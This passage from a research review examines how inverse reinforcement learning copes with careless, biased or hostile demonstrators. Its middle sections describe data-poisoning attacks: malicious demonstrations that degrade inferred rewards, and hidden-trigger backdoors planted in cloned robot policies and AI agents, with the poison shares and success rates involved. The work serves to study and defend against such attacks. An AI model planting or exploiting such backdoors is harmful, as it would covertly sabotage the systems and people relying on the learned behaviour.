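The theorem assumes that the learner matches the mixed feature counts. In the experiments, the learner instead trained a new policy to maximise the inferred reward, and such a policy can do better or worse than the theorem predicts.

It usually does better when the honest demonstrators are good, as on the two-route cliff grid, where its performance did not drop until about half of the data was bad.

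The robot can do much worse near the tipping point. Suppose the honest demonstrators are so careless that they take the short route on 49% of trips, and that attackers, who supply a tenth of the data, take it on 60%. The two groups are hard to tell apart. But the overall share rises to 50.1%, the inferred edge penalty falls just below 1, and the robot switches permanently to the cliff route. It loses 4 points per trip, whereas a learner that matches feature counts would lose at most 0.14.

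Alipanah reports that returns in the experiments often declined almost linearly as delta and epsilon grew, as the theorem predicts, rather than dropping suddenly, as one would expect given the above. The drops may have come at different points in different runs and averaged out to a slope, or the trained policies may have kept enough randomness to partly match the feature counts. Either way, the results don't confirm the argument behind the theorem.

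Another strong assumption is that the attacker knows the exact reward weights. People use IRL because they can't write the reward down, so it would be odd for an attacker to have those weights. Alipanah presents this as a worst case and leaves less informed attackers to future work. In practice, rough knowledge may be enough, since anybody can see that a robot shouldn't drop the cups. But the experiments don't show how quickly the harm shrinks as the attacker's knowledge gets worse.

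The worlds are also tiny. Computing the malicious policy takes more computation as the number of states grows, and Alipanah considers the method infeasible for large or continuous environments. This limits what researchers can test more than it limits real saboteurs, who can do damage without the worst possible demonstrations.

*Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) is a paper from the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Its abstract, on the research site Synapse Social, describes an "adversarial demonstrator framework" in which altering 10% of the demonstrations does up to three times as much damage as adding 10% random ones. Alipanah's thesis, which Pant supervised, cites the paper as Alipanah's earlier work and repeats the threefold figure, so the two are not independent evidence.

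That figure doesn't quite match the comparison of 10% malicious with 50% random data, which would suggest a factor of five if damage grew in proportion to the amount of random data. Both can be true if the first random demonstrations do more damage than later ones. The paper's project page calls the attack "black-box", meaning the attacker can't see inside the system, whereas the thesis calls it white-box. The thesis's label is more accurate because the attacker has to know the true reward.

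### Demonstrators who want the exact opposite

A cruder kind of attacker makes no attempt to hide. In Koev (2024), in *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, malicious demonstrators maximise the negative of the true reward. The learner used adversarial IRL, which works much like GAIL but also recovers a reward. (The "adversary" in that name is part of the algorithm and has nothing to do with sabotage.)

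In a poster by Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone, the learner did as well with 10% malicious data as with none, but failed to learn the reward at all with the two other mixtures. The poster concludes that malicious demonstrations had a great impact even as a small portion of the data, but the 10% result contradicts this. The experiment is minor evidence, from a student project with three mixtures, though it fits the pattern of a learner that maximises the inferred reward and is unaffected by bad data until the amount passes a threshold.

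A demonstrator with completely opposed preferences can even help the learner. On the cliff grid, a saboteur who follows the Boltzmann rule with a beta of −1 takes the short route on 98% of trips. A learner given this beta could reverse the preference and recover the correct penalty of 2. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who compare pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrating. Its method learned to invert the answers of a consistently hostile rater in a group with three reliable ones. When the rater was hostile only some of the time, the method gave the answers less weight but didn't invert them. Alipanah's attacker, who mostly resembles the expert, would be even harder to exploit this way.

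### Hidden triggers in cloned policies

Most recent work on poisoned demonstrations concerns behavioural cloning and a different kind of harm. In what security researchers call a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the learner to perform normally until a particular signal appears, and then to misbehave.

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied a simulated car-racing game. Tampering with about 2.3% of the data was enough to make the learner take the attacker's chosen action almost every time a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies scored 839 on average, compared with 841 for clean ones, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the problem. The damage depended heavily on timing. In a test where the untriggered policy scored 833, triggering it at 100 random moments lowered the score only to 795,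 but triggering it at 100 well-chosen moments lowered it to −4,732. These averages come from one game, and the demonstrations came from a trained program.

Bühler and Schutera got a similar result on a real robot arm that had to put a Lego brick on a black square. When they added three poisoned recordings to 320 clean ones, the robot succeeded in about half of its ordinary trials but in none of those with a trigger word in the instruction. With a single poisoned recording, it succeeded in 6.7% of trials with the trigger word. The unusual word also lowered the success rate of the robot trained only on clean data, to 28%, so the 6.7% should be compared with that figure rather than with 50%.

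Poisoning the same share of LeRobot's community collection, about 1%, would take around 230 recordings. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack would still work at that scale. If its success depends on the number of poisoned recordings rather than their share, as research on language models suggests, an attacker might need far fewer.

By November 2026, the attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) achieved the attacker's goal 86% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, while the robot still completed 95% of its normal tasks in simulation. But this attack and the one in *BadVLA* (2025) also change how the model trains, which someone who only uploads recordings can't do. The two studies are therefore more relevant to buying a trained model from a stranger than to accepting a stranger's demonstrations. *Malice in Agentland* covers both risks for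 AI agents that learn from records of web browsing and tool use, and finds that attackers can plant backdoors at several stages of data collection.

The limit on Alipanah's attacker does not cover the harm from backdoors. It applies to the loss in average return under the conditions of the demonstrations, where a backdoor causes almost no loss. A backdoor does all its harm later, in situations that the attacker chooses.

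None of these studies infers a reward, so it is unclear how far their results apply to IRL. Listing the features by hand gives some protection, because a trigger that isn't on the list can't enter the reward. IRL methods that learn a reward directly from camera images have no such list, so a trigger could presumably affect their rewards much as it affects a cloned policy. The error would then pass to every policy trained on the reward.

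### Competing claims to be first

Kalra and colleagues' claim to present the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning is too broad. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) had already defined an adversary who may alter any fraction of the data below one half, in any way. They showed that ordinary cloning deteriorated sharply as that fraction rose to 20%, and proposed a robust alternative. They claim the first such definition in imitation learning, and the first guarantee against arbitrary corruption for learners that can't practise in the environment.

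A year later, Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, tested imitation learning on a simulated lunar lander with experts who stealthily altered some of their demonstrations. Dasgupta cites several earlier studies, including some in which the demonstrator openly plays against the learner. *BadVLA*, which claims the first untargeted backdoor attack on robot models that combine vision and language, also appeared six months before the paper by Kalra and colleagues. Kalra and colleagues were therefore first only with the particular type of poisoning they applied to behavioural cloning.

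Some of the disagreement is about words. In 2021, Hussein and colleagues used "adversarial demonstrations" to mean any demonstrations that depart from the optimal policy, which would include an honest beginner's. Liu and colleagues' definition covers a broken sensor as well as a saboteur. They assume an adversary to prepare for the worst, without claiming that anyone hostile exists.

Alipanah makes a more careful claim, that malicious demonstrations have received far less attention than suboptimal ones and that nobody had systematically studied how they affect maximum entropy IRL. The claim is fair. *Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, had raised the subject before Koev fed malicious demonstrations to an IRL algorithm in 2024, but Koev's attackers did not hide their demonstrations or optimise them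 to harm the learner.

There is therefore still little work on sabotage in reward inference. The thesis, the conference paper and the poster all describe one line of research. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025), a project page, extends the attack to adversarial IRL in small simulated environments. Alipanah also tried to detect the malicious demonstrations, with mixed success.

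Every attacker in this work on rewards is a computer program. None of the studies asked people to spoil a data set without getting caught, so they offer no evidence about how subtle, consistent or patient human saboteurs would be. Such an experiment needn't be expensive, since Milli and Dragan used only sixty online workers to study how people teach, and a group of that size could be enough to study sabotage too.

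## Is a noise model good enough for biased, self-interested or hostile demonstrators?

A designer rarely knows whether demonstrators were careless, misinformed, bored or hostile, so it would be useful if a learner could treat them all as Boltzmann-rational and still infer a usable reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the learner infers the wrong reward.

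### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner assumes one function, f, while the demonstrator really follows another, g. With unlimited recordings the learner sees the demonstrator's exact policy and looks for a reward such that

f(inferred reward) = g(true reward)

The model still works despite the mismatch if the inferred reward is close enough to the true one, whatever the true reward is. "Close enough" can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies, so a robot that maximises the inferred reward also maximises the true one. It can also mean that both rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the robot can't carry out the best policy and has to use a worse one.

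Multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping and redistribution all leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Redistribution applies when an action can land the robot in several places. It raises the reward for landing in one place and lowers it for another, while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only in these three ways.

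### What the standard models tolerate

A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error. Each pattern of best actions fits exactly one group of rewards with the same optimal policies, so a demonstrator who shows the wrong pattern leads the learner to the wrong group. Even flawless demonstrations don't reveal the full ranking. On the cliff grid with the 14-step inland route, a perfect demonstrator takes the 10-step route whether the edge penalty is 1.5 or 3, so the demonstrations don't show whether the short route is better than the inland one, as it is at 1.5, or worse, as it is at 3.

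A Boltzmann learner is much more robust. It recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state. The learner gives the most frequent action the highest value, so the size of that action's lead doesn't matter. If several actions tie for best, they must be equally frequent. Strictly, every action must also occur sometimes, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat a missing action as a rare one.

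A demonstrator can make many errors and still pass the test if the errors are scattered. In a state with eight actions, a demonstrator who is wrong 70% of the time can pass by choosing the best action 30% of the time and each of the other seven 10% of the time. But if all the errors go to the same wrong action, the demonstrator fails once the error rate reaches 50%.

Ranking all policies correctly is much harder than finding the optimal one. A Boltzmann learner does so only if its sole error is in beta, which just rescales the reward. Suppose a demonstrator slips on 1% of moves, and each slip loses 2 units in an open field or 100 at a cliff edge. The learner finds the right optimal policy but infers a loss of 4.6 for either slip. It therefore prefers a policy that slips once at the edge (inferred loss 4.6, true loss 100) to one that slips three times in the field (inferred loss 13.8, true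 loss 6).

Maximum causal entropy IRL likewise recovers the ranking only if its version of beta is the only thing wrong with the model. But the "most frequent action" test doesn't work for it, because the demonstrators it assumes may favour a road with many decent routes over a road with the single best one. Suppose one road leads to a route worth −10 and another leads to five routes worth −11 each. Such a demonstrator takes the second road on 65% of trips, and a Boltzmann learner would wrongly conclude that the best route starts there. On the cliff grid, each branch of the fork has only one route, so the two models agree and the test applies to both.

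### The test applied to each kind of imperfection

Most of the examples in this table come from earlier sections.

| Kind | Example | Is the best action the most frequent? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording error | The camera confuses the two routes on 10% of trips | Yes |
| Slip of execution | A coin toss decides a fifth of trips | Yes, on 89% of trips |
| Bounded planning | A driver who looks three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake | No, where the cost lies further ahead |
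| False belief or bias | Belief in an imaginary fence puts 90% of trips on the cliff route | No |
| Low skill | A careless person with a beta of 0.25 takes the short route on 27% of trips | Yes |
| Low effort | A bored worker takes the short route on 98% of trips | No |
| Body the learner cannot copy | A long-legged demonstrator covers the long route in 5 strides | The robot doesn't have the same actions |
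| Teaching by exaggeration | A teacher goes far inland on half the trips | No, it ties with a worse one |
| Concealment | Rangers visit the best site on 60% of patrols, the worst on 40% and the middle one never | Yes, but the ranking is wrong |
| Self-interested misleading | Someone who wants the short route used 30% of the time demonstrates 60% | No, in that person's own recordings |
| Sabotage | A tenth of the recordings all take the short route | Yes here, but not always in rarely visited states |

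The noise model handles slips and mild clumsiness, but it fails for the fence and the bored worker, whose errors all go in the same direction.

"Best" in this test means best given the recorded state, but the demonstrator may have known more. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records, for instance, can lack observations that the clinician had. Suppose most patients with a certain chart have an allergy that the chart omits. The doctor rightly avoids the usual drug, and the learner concludes that the drug is a poor choice for everyone with that chart. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal.

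### Why a small minority can matter

When a learner pools its recordings, the test applies to the pooled data for each state separately. Recordings that make up ten per cent of the pool can therefore provide far more than ten per cent of the evidence about a particular state.

Suppose honest demonstrators supply 900 of 1,000 recordings and reach a certain state in 2% of them. An attacker supplies the other 100 and visits the state in every one. The data then contain 18 honest visits and 100 hostile ones, so about 85% of the visits come from the attacker. Even if the honest demonstrators always act correctly there, an attacker who always takes the same wrong action makes it the most common one. An attacker with just over 2% of the recordings would still supply most of the visits to that state.

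Good demonstrators rarely visit dangerous states, so honest demonstrations provide little evidence about the states where a mistake does the most harm. This may be relevant to Alipanah's simulated attackers, whose errors tended to cluster near the cliff.

Honest mistakes can also cause this. Beginners get into trouble more often than experts, so they supply much of the evidence about how to get out of it. If they all panic in the same way, the learner infers that panicking is the right response.

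Defining the reward with only a few features gives some protection. If every edge cell shares one penalty, honest choices elsewhere on the grid also count as evidence about the cell where the attacker is active. A reward with a separate value for each state, or a neural network flexible enough to represent one, gives less protection.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Many human errors take one of these forms, including myopia and the belief in the imaginary fence.

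Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate the problem with a traveller who can go straight from A to C or stop at B on the way. For example, suppose two people use a discount factor of 0.95 per step and both get 2 for going straight. The first gets nothing for stopping at B, while the second gains 95 on reaching B and loses 100 on leaving it for C. The stop is worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0 to the second person too, so they behave identically. But a robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.90 should go straight for the first person and stop at B for the second, to whom the stop is now worth 95 − 0.90 × 100 = 5. No learner can serve both people correctly if it sees only their behaviour and wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.90.

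Their example of wrong dynamics is a slippery grid, where a move to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three landings. Another gives −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Moves to the left get the same amounts with the signs reversed. Both reward functions average 1 for a move to the right and −1 for a move to the left, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. Without the slipperiness, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

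### How large the error can be

Under the 2023 theorems, a reward is either equivalent to the true reward or not, so a trivial error counts as a failure just as a disastrous one does. The 2024 sequel measures the size of the error. It takes the smallest reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from each original, scales both to length 1, and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs score close to 0.5, meaning the two rewards are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward can lose only a small share of the possible return.

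By this measure, small mismatches can cause large errors. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however close the assumed discount factor or dynamics are to the real ones. When the observed policy contains small errors, no guarantee better than 1 is possible under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, such as the Boltzmann model.

The proof about small errors in the policy relies on people who are almost indifferent. Someone who takes the short route on 49.9% of trips prefers the long one, while someone who takes it on 50.1% prefers the short one, but it would take a very large number of recordings to tell them apart. With a beta of 1, the routes differ in value by only 0.004, so confusing the two people does little harm. But if beta is 0.001, the same behaviour comes from someone choosing very carelessly between routes that differ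 by 4 units, and a robot that infers the wrong preference loses 4 units on every trip.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the argument to other behavioural models. For example, any model that calculates behaviour from optimal Q-values is no more robust to wrong dynamics. This complicates replacing the noise model with a model of bias, because a designer who slightly misjudges the strength of someone's myopia also has the wrong discount factor. Yet in Chan and colleagues' simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often good enough.

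The same paper also weakens one argument for IRL, that an inferred reward can be reused in a new environment. Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can rank policies in opposite orders once the dynamics change in a single state. If nothing restricts what the reward could be, an inferred reward is therefore not guaranteed to transfer.

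### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, despite a negative result. They show that when actions are continuous, one can construct for any data set a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator has a strong bias towards exactly the actions in the data set and no others. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. That is reasonable for honest people, whose biases don't depend on which of their actions end up in a data set, but less reassuring for a saboteur, who can choose the recordings with the learner in mind.

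Their good news is that, on average over data sets,

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

so a better model of the demonstrator means a tighter limit on the error. The divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and c says how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

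The result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make the action attractive again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, a bigger reward for chocolate shouldn't make you switch back to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues give a small grid that violates it, where going up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

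They also derive limits for particular biases. For wrong dynamics, the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the dynamics / (1 − discount)²

This bound is too loose to be reassuring. With five actions, a largest reward of 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their grids, an error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1,000, even though the squared error in the reward can't exceed 9 in those grids.

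Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the formula. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would misfire, people who were myopic, and people who were still learning a lunar-landing game. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game, many of whom failed to allow for gravity and crashed too early. The inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate as they moved the learner's model from a near-optimal player towards a clone of these ten.

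Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, because that distance can be small for opposite rewards and large for equivalent ones. They also find the log-concavity assumption opaque and think it unrealistic to assume that a single reward fits best.

The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate study what could happen for the worst possible reward, while Hong and colleagues measure what happens on average for one true reward. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner also inferred only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it couldn't confuse a simple reward with one that adds 95 at B and subtracts 100 afterwards. Their results support the noise model for simple rewards but provide little evidence about rewards represented by a neural network with thousands of parameters.

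### Wrong assumptions about the options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging.

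In simulations on four grids with lava, the human and the robot had different lists of possible paths. The simulations measured how much less return the robot got than a robot that had the right list.

| Best path | Robot's list compared with the human's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Overlapping | −0.001 |
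| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Overlapping | 2.059 |

The typical (median) loss was zero in every row, so the last row's large average comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These happen when the human picks the least bad of several poor paths and the robot's list contains only better ones. The robot then mistakes the human's choice for the worst path available and infers the opposite of the truth.

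The cliff grid can produce the same reversal. Suppose someone doesn't know about the long route and chooses between the short route, worth −14, and a walk of 8 steps that crosses 6 edge cells, worth −20. They take the short route, partly to avoid the edge. A robot that thinks they were choosing between the short and long routes infers that they don't mind the edge. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a long list of options, which makes this reversal less likely. However, they tested this mostly with random lists, and real people don't overlook options at random.

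### The case for keeping the noise model

Defenders of the noise model can accept every theorem and still use the model. Often they need only a robot that behaves well, not the demonstrator's true preferences, and Skalse and Abate say they wrote mainly with those preferences in mind. Banerjee and colleagues, who model bias themselves, grant that imitation works when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the demonstrated ones.

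The theorems also assume unlimited data and, in their strongest form, unrestricted rewards. The traveller's reward of 95 followed by a loss of 100 is strange, and the example needs stranger rewards as the two discount factors get closer. With 0.95 and 0.949, the gain and loss have to be 4,750 and 5,000. A designer who allows only a few sensible features rules out most of these rewards. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But restricting the rewards helps only if the true reward is among those the designer allows.

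Data from people give this defence mixed support. In Kim and colleagues' motorway task, policies from standard IRL overtook every car at rates that differed from the participants' by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Modelling limited foresight reduced this gap only slightly, to 11.9 points. It helped much more in the road-crossing task, where it reduced the average gap in success rates from 28 points to 18. The standard method's pedestrians were too hasty, standing still 15.5 points less often than real people did, compared with 4.9 points for the limited-foresight model.

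The defence is weakest where the demonstrated behaviour is itself the problem, because copying a bored worker or a saboteur accurately is not a success. Settling for accurate copying also gives up much of the reason for inferring a reward, which was to use it in new settings. The noise model is probably good enough for slips and moderate clumsiness in a familiar environment with a short list of features, but it isn't good enough when demonstrators share a false belief or a wish to finish early.

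### Evidence from people that would settle the matter

Simulations can't show how often real people fail the "most frequent action" test, because the researcher decides how the simulated people err. An experiment with real people would require knowing their reward, and a game with paid points, like Milli and Dragan's, can make it roughly known.

Researchers could assign participants to groups at random. Some would play for points. Each of the others would hear a false rumour about a fence, get paid per recording, earn a bonus if the robot later favoured them, or earn a bonus for spoiling the data without getting caught. Kim and colleagues suggest using time pressure to make people plan less far ahead, which would come close to assigning them a bias.

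The researchers would then check whether the best action was the most frequent one in each state, making extra recordings for rare and dangerous states. They would also infer rewards with the noise model and competing models, train robots on those rewards, and score the robots by the game's real points, both in the original game and in one with different dynamics. If the noise model's robots did as well as the others in both games for every group, there would be little reason to use a more complicated model. If they did as well only in the original game, the noise model would be useful for imitating people but not for learning what they want.

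People never care only about points, since they also get tired and bored. Paying some participants twice as much per point would give a rough check. If they behaved very differently from the others, the points were not the whole reward.

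## Can a learner tell which demonstrations are bad, and why?

A designer who knows that the demonstrators believe in an imaginary fence can correct for the belief, and one who knows that they are saboteurs can discard their recordings. Usually, though, the learner has only the recordings. Suppose three people each take the short route past the cliff on 88% of trips:

| Person | Why they walk along the edge | What a robot should learn |
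|---|---|---|
| Climber | Has excellent balance and minds an edge cell only 0.5 | Take the short route when working for the climber |
| Walker | Minds the risk of falling as much as most people, but believes in the fence | Take the long route |
| Saboteur | Knows there is no fence and wants the robot to fall | Nothing |

Maximum entropy IRL infers an edge penalty of 0.5 from all three.

### Many explanations of the same behaviour

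Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases, mistakes and false beliefs. A behavioural model is the learner's assumption about the planner. Any pair of reward function and planner that reproduces the person's policy is a possible explanation of their behaviour.

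Any reward function can explain any policy. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner (a rule for turning rewards into policies) that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. More demonstrations can't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the exact policy and the environment.

A robot that doesn't know the reward function can lose a lot of reward by choosing badly. Suppose each of two routes could be worth anything from −1 to 1. A robot that always takes the short route loses 2, the largest possible loss, if that route is worth −1 and the long one is worth 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no rule can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which says that for every policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

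When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
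- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. Every explanation must therefore contain enough information to reproduce the policy. These three explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy, so no other explanation can be much shorter.

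A learner also can't use simplicity to distinguish the true reward from its exact opposite. If you reverse the sign of every reward and suppose that the person seeks the lowest total, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only two minus signs. On the cliff grid, this would mean that the person enjoys every step and every edge cell but always chooses the route they enjoy less. A robot that accepted this explanation and tried to maximize the reversed reward would look for the longest possible walk along the cliff.

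A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't solve it either, because one could combine two absurd explanations, each covering half the states.

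They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, since it must include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of their argument. If the shortest program that predicts someone's behaviour does compute it from their wants and plans, the true explanation is about as short as the absurd ones, but the learner still couldn't use length to choose between them.

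One could object that the same argument seems to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the state in which the universe began, which doesn't trouble physicists. But the division matters less in physics, because a physicist who divides the two oddly can still predict the same observations. A robot that divides behaviour wrongly will pursue the wrong goal.

Maximum entropy IRL avoids having to learn the planner by assuming one in advance, so the reward it infers depends on that assumption as well as on the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues trained a network to learn the planner and the reward together, but it failed almost completely without such an assumption.

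### Assumptions about people

People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

On the cliff grid, suppose the designer thinks there is a 60% chance that someone who walks along the edge believes in the fence, a 30% chance that they are a climber and a 10% chance that they are a saboteur. All three are equally likely to produce the recordings, so these probabilities stay the same however many trips are recorded. The designer can still use them to choose a cautious robot, but they come entirely from what the designer already believed about people.

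Knowing how someone reached a decision can help a learner interpret it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer who knew what its variables stood for could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. That knowledge is much harder to get for a human brain.

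If Alice is human, an observer could watch her play when she already knows Bob's cards. But this test also relies on assumptions, such as that she wants the same thing in both games.

### Watching people in several environments

A learner that knows how people plan can learn a lot about their reward function by observing them in a second environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or use different discount factors. The experts all choose actions in the way that the soft version of maximum entropy IRL assumes.

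With one such expert, the learner can't determine the soft value of each state, because any set of soft values matches the behaviour under some reward. In a world with 100 states and four actions, this leaves 100 unknowns, and a second expert adds 100 more. But the two experts must have the same reward for every state and action, which gives 400 equations. The learner can recover the reward, apart from an added constant, exactly when these equations fix 199 of the 200 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues express this as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check.

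No number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. An expert may get 5 extra units of reward for every sunny day, but their choices never show this because they can't affect the weather. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't affect the weather either.

These results don't help if the planner is unknown, because a planner can treat each environment differently. The climber and the walker would both take the short route on many other grids. Showing everyone that there is no fence would let a learner tell them apart, because only the walker would switch to the long route.

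The saboteur can copy either the walker or the climber. Copying the walker now produces good demonstrations, at least on this grid, while copying the climber produces demonstrations that the learner can't distinguish from a real climber's.

### Asking the demonstrator

A robot can also ask for help. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose someone carrying coffee always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The method gives each feature its own beta, which multiplies the feature's reward weight. If that beta is close to zero, any weight fits the demonstrations, so the learner can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

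The method decides whether a feature varies unusually widely by comparing the demonstrations with simulated ones, some from planners that account for the feature and some from planners that ignore it. The robot then uses a fixed sentence to name the feature it is unsure about and ask for more demonstrations that take it into account. It assumes a high beta for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low beta in the original ones.

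In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, these targeted requests generally worked better than requests about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, after showing what it had learned, or by naming the feature. The learned reward improved by 2.1% of the range of true scores among the test paths when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 1.8% without guidance and by 1.6% after the robot showed what it had learned.

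Most of this difference came from the adjusted betas. Without them, the demonstrations that followed a named feature made the reward 1.7% worse. When the researchers applied the adjusted betas to all three kinds of teaching, the differences were no longer statistically significant. People usually reported concentrating on the named feature, so naming it did change how they taught. When the robot only showed what it had learned, they often misjudged what it had got wrong. But they found all three kinds of teaching about equally demanding, and only five of the twelve preferred having a feature named.

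The study did not test whether a robot can identify which feature real demonstrations neglect, because the researchers always gave it the right feature to name. They also told participants in advance that every feature mattered, so no participant had to reveal whether they had neglected a feature or didn't care about it.

This method can miss a false belief that all the demonstrators share. The more firmly they believe the fence exists, the less their routes vary, and the less reason the robot has to ask about the edge. Saboteurs can answer the robot's questions with more bad demonstrations.

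### Taking the median instead of the average

If the designer can't find out why some demonstrations are bad, limiting their influence may be enough. Liu and colleagues do this for behavioural cloning when an adversary may have altered any minority of the recorded moves. Here delta is a fraction of moves, not of whole demonstrations.

Their method relies on the median-of-means, which splits the data into random batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of those averages. Suppose there are 15 recorded trip lengths, and one of them is a false reading of 130 steps:

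| Batch | Trip lengths | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| B | 10, 9, 10 | 9.7 |
| C | 10, 11, 10 | 10.3 |
| D | 9, 10, 11 | 10 |
| E | 10, 10, 130 | 50 |

The average of all 15 is 18, but the median of the five batch averages is 10. Replacing 130 with a million would not change the median.

Liu and colleagues require a batch size of at most 1 / (3 × delta), where delta is the fraction of moves that are bad. A bad move can spoil only the batch it is in, so at most a third of the batches contain one. If delta is 0.1, a batch can hold three moves. If delta is above one third, a batch would have to hold less than one move, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the limit of one half that their definition sets for delta.

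To learn a policy, the method applies the same idea to the policy's error in predicting the recorded moves. It trains the policy against a rival policy. In each round, it compares their errors on every batch, finds the batch with the median difference, and uses only that batch to update both. It updates each policy to predict better than the other.

The guarantee limits the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's. Part of this limit shrinks as the data set grows, at about the same rate as for ordinary cloning on clean data. The other part depends on delta and on how well the method solves its optimisation problem, and more data doesn't remove it. The corresponding limit on lost return is looser, because it multiplies the square root of the error by 1 / (1 − discount)². With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, this product is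 about 3,200, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the limit is informative only if the formula's unstated constant is below about 0.03.

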